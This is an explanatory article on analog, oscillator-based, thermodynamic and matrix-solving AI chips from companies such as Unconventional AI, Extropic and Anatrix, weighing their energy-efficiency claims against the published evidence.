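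Software has probably changed the most. Mythic's tools now accept networks written in PyTorch and TensorFlow, and the company says a German research study rated them the most mature among makers of in-memory processors, a group that doesn't include Nvidia. EnCharge's Verma says programmers can use the EN100 as they would a GPU. Peddie advises them to test this on their own models because reduced precision affects accuracy.

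EnCharge has the best claim to a new technical approach. Verma dates the approach to 2017, when the Princeton laboratory began computing with precise capacitors. The capacitors avoid the drift and programming errors of flash and resistive cells but take up much more area.

Most of the performance claims still rest on the companies' own tests or forecasts. Mythic calls its language-model results internal benchmarks, EnCharge has not named a workload for its claimed 20-fold advantage, and TetraMem's efficiency figure is a target. Mythic also says Honda and the US Department of Defense have validated its technology, but it has not published their measurements.

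## Can networks be redesigned to suit analog devices?

Researchers developed today's neural networks on digital chips and kept the ones that ran well there. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. If so, testing analog chips on today's networks favours digital chips, and a fairer test would use networks designed for analog devices.

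Hooker's main example is deep learning. Most of its algorithms existed by 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications it requires. Deep networks became widely accepted only after researchers began running them on GPUs. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores for a network that recognised cats, and a year later researchers did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Hooker warned that specialised chips make unusual ideas more expensive to try. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but much worse on GPUs and TPUs.

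Matrix multiplication suits analog arrays too, so the selection has not worked entirely against them. But other features of today's networks make analog errors worse. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives text diffusion as an example of a method that hardware built for Transformers could crowd out. LLaDA-8B, a text diffusion model, lost much less accuracy than Llama-3-8B on Feng and colleagues' flash-based chips, so the same analog hardware can look better or worse depending on the kind of network it runs.

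Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The argument gives a reason to look for networks that suit analog devices, but it can't show that good ones exist. Several companies are now trying to build such networks.

### Computing with oscillators

Unconventional AI raised $475 million in December 2025, more than Mythic has raised in total. Unconventional's chief executive, Naveen Rao, earlier sold Nervana to Intel. In June 2026 the company released Un-0, a series of image generators that compute with oscillators.

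An oscillator is a circuit whose voltage repeats the same cycle. Its phase, the point it has reached in the cycle, is an angle that can represent a number. Connected oscillators pull on each other's phases, and the standard description of this is the Kuramoto model:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, ωᵢ is its natural frequency, and Kᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator j pulls on oscillator i.

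Three oscillators with the same natural frequency can produce a two-pixel image. One serves as a control, with its phase set to 0 degrees, and acts on the other two with coupling strengths of +1 and −1. From almost any starting point, the positively coupled oscillator settles at the control's phase, and the negatively coupled one settles at 180 degrees, the opposite side of the cycle. If 0 degrees represents white and 180 represents black, one pixel is white and the other is black. Setting the control to 180 degrees swaps the two colors.

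Un-0 does this with thousands of oscillators, as Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* describes:

1. The program gives a large group of oscillators random phases.
2. It sets a small control group to phases that stand for a category, such as trains.
3. The control group pulls the others towards a pattern for that category.
4. After a while, the program records all the phases.
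5. A decoder, which is a small conventional network, turns the phases into pixels.

Different random starts give different pictures of the same category. In training, Unconventional AI adjusted the oscillators' couplings and frequencies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (2026).

All the published results come from simulations on digital computers. The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On 32×32-pixel images, Un-0's FID improved from 11.01 with 1,024 oscillators to 8.76 with 4,096. On 64×64-pixel images, it reached 6.74 with 16,384 oscillators, the largest number so far.

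The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* calls the results comparable to those of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Unconventional AI makes a weaker claim, comparing Un-0 with established methods as they were when they first appeared. It also acknowledges that "conventional generators are still stronger on absolute quality and parameter efficiency".

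The thousandfold energy figure is a five-year goal from a slide by Unconventional AI's Krishnamoorthy in *The next substrate for intelligence*. The slide cites biology as evidence that such efficiency is possible. Bornstein, Appenzeller and Raghuram (2025) wrote in *Investing in Unconventional* that analog designs could "theoretically" use about a thousand times less power. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, co-led the company's $475 million funding round. By October 2026 Unconventional AI had developed one test chip and nearly finished another, but Nellis reports no measurements from either.

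### How much could settling save?

A university team has published an energy estimate for a similar design. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation*, replaced the phases with voltages on capacitors and connected every pair of capacitors through a programmable resistor. The voltages start at random and follow the rule

dx/dt = Ax + b

where x is the list of voltages, A holds the couplings, and b gives each capacitor a constant push. Each voltage stops when it reaches a fixed upper or lower limit. The couplings stay the same for every category, and only the pushes change. Un-0 has to change some of its couplings whenever the user asks for a different category, which would take time and recalibration on a physical chip.

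Sun, Liu and colleagues simulated a 64-capacitor version of the circuit in detail and projected from the results that a 4,096-capacitor version would use about 111 nanojoules per image to settle. The energy is this low partly because the values stay analog until the end, so converters read each voltage only once. Those 4,096 conversions would use about 4 nanojoules at 8 bits, according to Murmann's formula.

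But the complete calculation takes 5.9 microjoules, and the decoder uses 98% of that. The team assumed that the decoder would run on an in-memory chip. If it ran on a GPU, the energy per image would rise to millijoules, even though the analog part would be unchanged.

A specialised digital chip could run the same model and would be harder to beat than a GPU. It would calculate the movement of the voltages in small steps, each requiring 16.8 million multiply-accumulates (MACs). At the 31.35 TOPS/W of the digital in-memory design in *SLICE-CiM*, each step would use 1.1 microjoules and the decoder 5.5. With 50 steps, an image would take 59 microjoules, ten times as much as with the analog design. With ten steps, it would take 2.7 times as much as with the analog design. The number of steps needed is a guess, and both estimates leave out parts of a complete chip, but the analog advantage looks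 closer to tenfold than a thousandfold. A better way of running the decoder would help both designs.

Digital chips can simulate true oscillators efficiently too. The sine of a difference splits into products of sines and cosines, so all the pulls between oscillators in the Kuramoto model reduce to two matrix-vector multiplications per step, which GPUs are very good at.

The quality results are more encouraging. With 4,096 nodes, the team's voltage model had an FID of 6.40 and its oscillator model 5.37, both better than the 8.86 of Un-0, which has about twice as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team's two models also tolerated errors well. Rounding the stored values to 4 bits and adding 5% noise worsened their scores by less than 0.5. But part of the quality comes from the decoder. Without any oscillators, the oscillator model's decoder scored 10.14, better than the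 smallest Un-0's 11.16, though the decoder has 2.3 million parameters and that entire Un-0 model has 1.3 million.

### Drawing random samples

A language model does billions of multiplications to find the probability of each possible next token, then makes one random draw. Making that draw more efficient would save almost nothing. Extropic, a start-up near Boston, therefore wants to replace the model with one in which random draws make up most of the computation.

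Its chips are for energy-based models. Such a model gives every possible arrangement of its bits a number called an energy, which is unrelated to the chip's power consumption. The probability of an arrangement with energy E is proportional to e^(−E), so arrangements with lower energy are more probable.

Suppose a model has two bits, each +1 or −1, with an energy of −1 if they match and +1 if they differ. Each of the two matching pairs then has a probability of 44%, and each of the two differing pairs 6%. A method called Gibbs sampling draws pairs in these proportions:

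1. Start with any values.
2. Redraw one bit while holding the other fixed, with an 88% chance that they match.
3. Redraw the other bit in the same way.
4. Repeat many times, then read out the pair.

Nobody could list the probability of every arrangement of thousands of bits, but redrawing a bit depends only on the bits connected to it. Training adjusts the connections until the samples resemble real data, such as images.

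Extropic's circuit for one bit is a "pbit", whose voltage fluctuates randomly between two levels. The neighbouring pbits set a control voltage, which determines how much time the pbit spends at each level. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) argues that most of a GPU's energy goes into charging wires, so a chip whose circuits communicate only with their neighbours could save a great deal of energy. Ho and colleagues' figures for wires support the claim about where a GPU's energy goes.

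Gibbs sampling can be very slow when the connections are strong. If the two energies in the example were −5 and +5, a bit would take the opposite value from its neighbour only once in about 22,000 draws. The circuit would stay at (+1, +1) for a long time before reaching (−1, −1), although both are equally likely. Extropic's model starts from noise and removes it over several stages, so each stage can use a simpler energy function that is faster to sample.

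Extropic's claim that its chips could be 10,000 times as energy-efficient comes from this model. The company simulated small sections of a planned chip on small benchmarks and compared their energy use with that of conventional algorithms on GPUs. The hardware it had made by then showed only that the pbit circuit works. Extropic also paid an independent researcher to reproduce the results. The researcher used the company's simulation software, which can check the algorithm but not the energy use of a future chip.

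The comparison also changes both the algorithm and the hardware. A digital circuit can make the same draw by comparing a random number with a threshold, and a designer could place such circuits next to their neighbours too. Without a comparison against a digital chip built this way, it isn't clear how much of the 10,000-fold gain comes from analog randomness.

Normal Computing also uses the noise in circuits, and it has a chip, the CN101, intended for generating images and video. The company created the chip in June 2025 and first tested it that August, according to ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026). ARIA, the British research agency that funds the work, calls the result an early signal and says it is unclear how far the approach can scale. A thousandfold gain is again a target.

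### Solving an equation in one step

Anatrix, a Chinese company founded about a year ago, keeps conventional networks but tries to change how developers train them. Its AX100 chip solves matrix equations and builds on work a Peking University team published in *Nature Electronics* in October 2025 (Global Times, *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip*, 2026).

The pair 2x + y = 8 and x + 3y = 9 is a small matrix equation. In a typical circuit for solving it, two amplifiers put out voltages that represent x and y, and resistors multiply them by the four coefficients. The resulting currents flow against fixed currents that represent 8 and 9. Any difference between the opposing currents pushes the amplifiers' voltages up or down. The currents cancel when x = 3 and y = 2, and the voltages then hold steady until a converter reads them.

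For 128 equations, a digital chip using the standard method needs about 700,000 MACs, and doubling the number of equations multiplies the work by eight. The circuit's settling time depends much less on size. Small errors also matter less here than in a neural network, because checking an answer takes far less computation than finding it. If the circuit returned 2.9 and 2.1, putting those values back into the equations would give 7.9 and 9.2. Solving again for the shortfalls of 0.1 and −0.2 gives corrections of 0.1 and −0.1, and adding these to the first answer gives the exact one, 3 and 2.

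The AX100 solved an equation in under 100 nanoseconds in tests. *首颗全集成模拟计算芯片流片* (2026), a report from the Chinese trade site RFID世界网, puts the AX100's power at about 80 milliwatts, which works out to at most about 8 nanojoules per solution. Neither report gives the matrix size or the precision of the answer for this test, so the energy figure is hard to compare with a digital chip's.

Matrix equations matter for AI because of second-order training. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to the slope, which is how fast the network's error changes with that weight. Suppose the error is 50a² + 0.5b² and both weights, a and b, start at 1. The slopes are 100 and 1. If the software subtracts a hundredth of each slope, a reaches its best value, 0, in one step, but b falls by only 1%. Shrinking b a hundredfold would take about 460 steps. Larger steps would shrink b faster, but subtracting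 more than a fiftieth of each slope would move a further from 0 with every step.

Second-order training also uses the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. The curvatures here are 100 and 1, and dividing each slope by its curvature gives a step that brings both weights to 0 at once. When the weights affect each other, the curvatures form a matrix, and dividing by the curvature means solving a matrix equation. For a network with 3 million parameters, the full matrix would have 9 trillion entries, so practical methods approximate it with much smaller matrices. A chip like the AX100 could solve the equations for these smaller matrices.

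Anatrix tested the method on two small networks. The method reduced the resources needed to update the parameters by 92% for an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its inputs, and by 56% for a Transformer, the kind of network that language models use. The autoencoder had 2.93 million parameters and the Transformer had 2.72 million. Llama-3-8B has about 3,000 times as many as either.

These savings apply only to the updates, while most of the work in training usually goes into running the network and calculating the slopes. If updates made up a third of the total work, a 56% saving would cut the total by 19%. Second-order training could save more by reducing the number of steps, but a digital chip running the same method would need fewer steps too. The analog chip must also load a new matrix whenever the curvature changes, and the 100 nanoseconds may not include that loading time.

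Anatrix may find it easier to sell the chip for mobile base stations, which solve many small matrix equations under tight deadlines. In the company's own evaluation, the chip was 28 to 61 times as energy-efficient as the digital chips and GPUs it was compared with on a task using 128-by-128 matrices.

### Will the new methods scale?

The companies have gone different distances towards a useful product.

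| Company | Largest published demonstration | Evidence from a physical chip | Energy claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconventional AI | 64-by-64-pixel images, in simulation | no published measurements | 1,000-fold, a goal |
| Extropic | small generative benchmarks, in simulation | single pbit circuits work | 10,000-fold, from simulation |
| Normal Computing | first test of the CN101 | the chip produces data | 1,000-fold, a target |
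| Anatrix | training two networks with under 3 million parameters | solves an equation in under 100 nanoseconds | 28- to 61-fold on one wireless task |

None of the four has reported a language model of useful size. Larger models may also be hard to fit on a chip, because doubling the number of oscillators quadruples the couplings if every oscillator connects to every other. The largest Un-0, which makes pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, has 16,384 oscillators and would need up to 268 million couplings. That is four times the number of weights that TetraMem's MLX300 can hold. Sparser connections would need less hardware, but Sun, Liu and colleagues leave them to future work.

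Redesigning networks could bring a much larger gain than building a better multiplier. If GPU arithmetic keeps doubling in efficiency every 2.6 years, a thousandfold lead would last 26 years. Unconventional AI could miss its target by a factor of ten and still have a large enough lead to build a company on. Bornstein and colleagues think a gain on this scale is necessary to compete with Nvidia's hardware and software, and the record of companies with smaller advantages supports their view.

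But the hardware lottery works against these companies too. Deep learning could move to GPUs because gamers had already paid for their development. Oscillator and sampling chips have no such market, so their makers must pay for each new version themselves. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years to develop. She describes an analog neural chip from 1991 as promising but short-lived because each revision cost too much. AI tools may reduce this cost. Rao told Nellis that these tools had helped Unconventional AI move much faster than its original five-year plan for developing a product.

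Until the chips exist, researchers have to develop new methods in simulation, mostly on GPUs. They will run fewer experiments on a method that is slow to simulate, as happened with capsule networks, but a fast one may end up as a digital product because anyone with a GPU can already run it.
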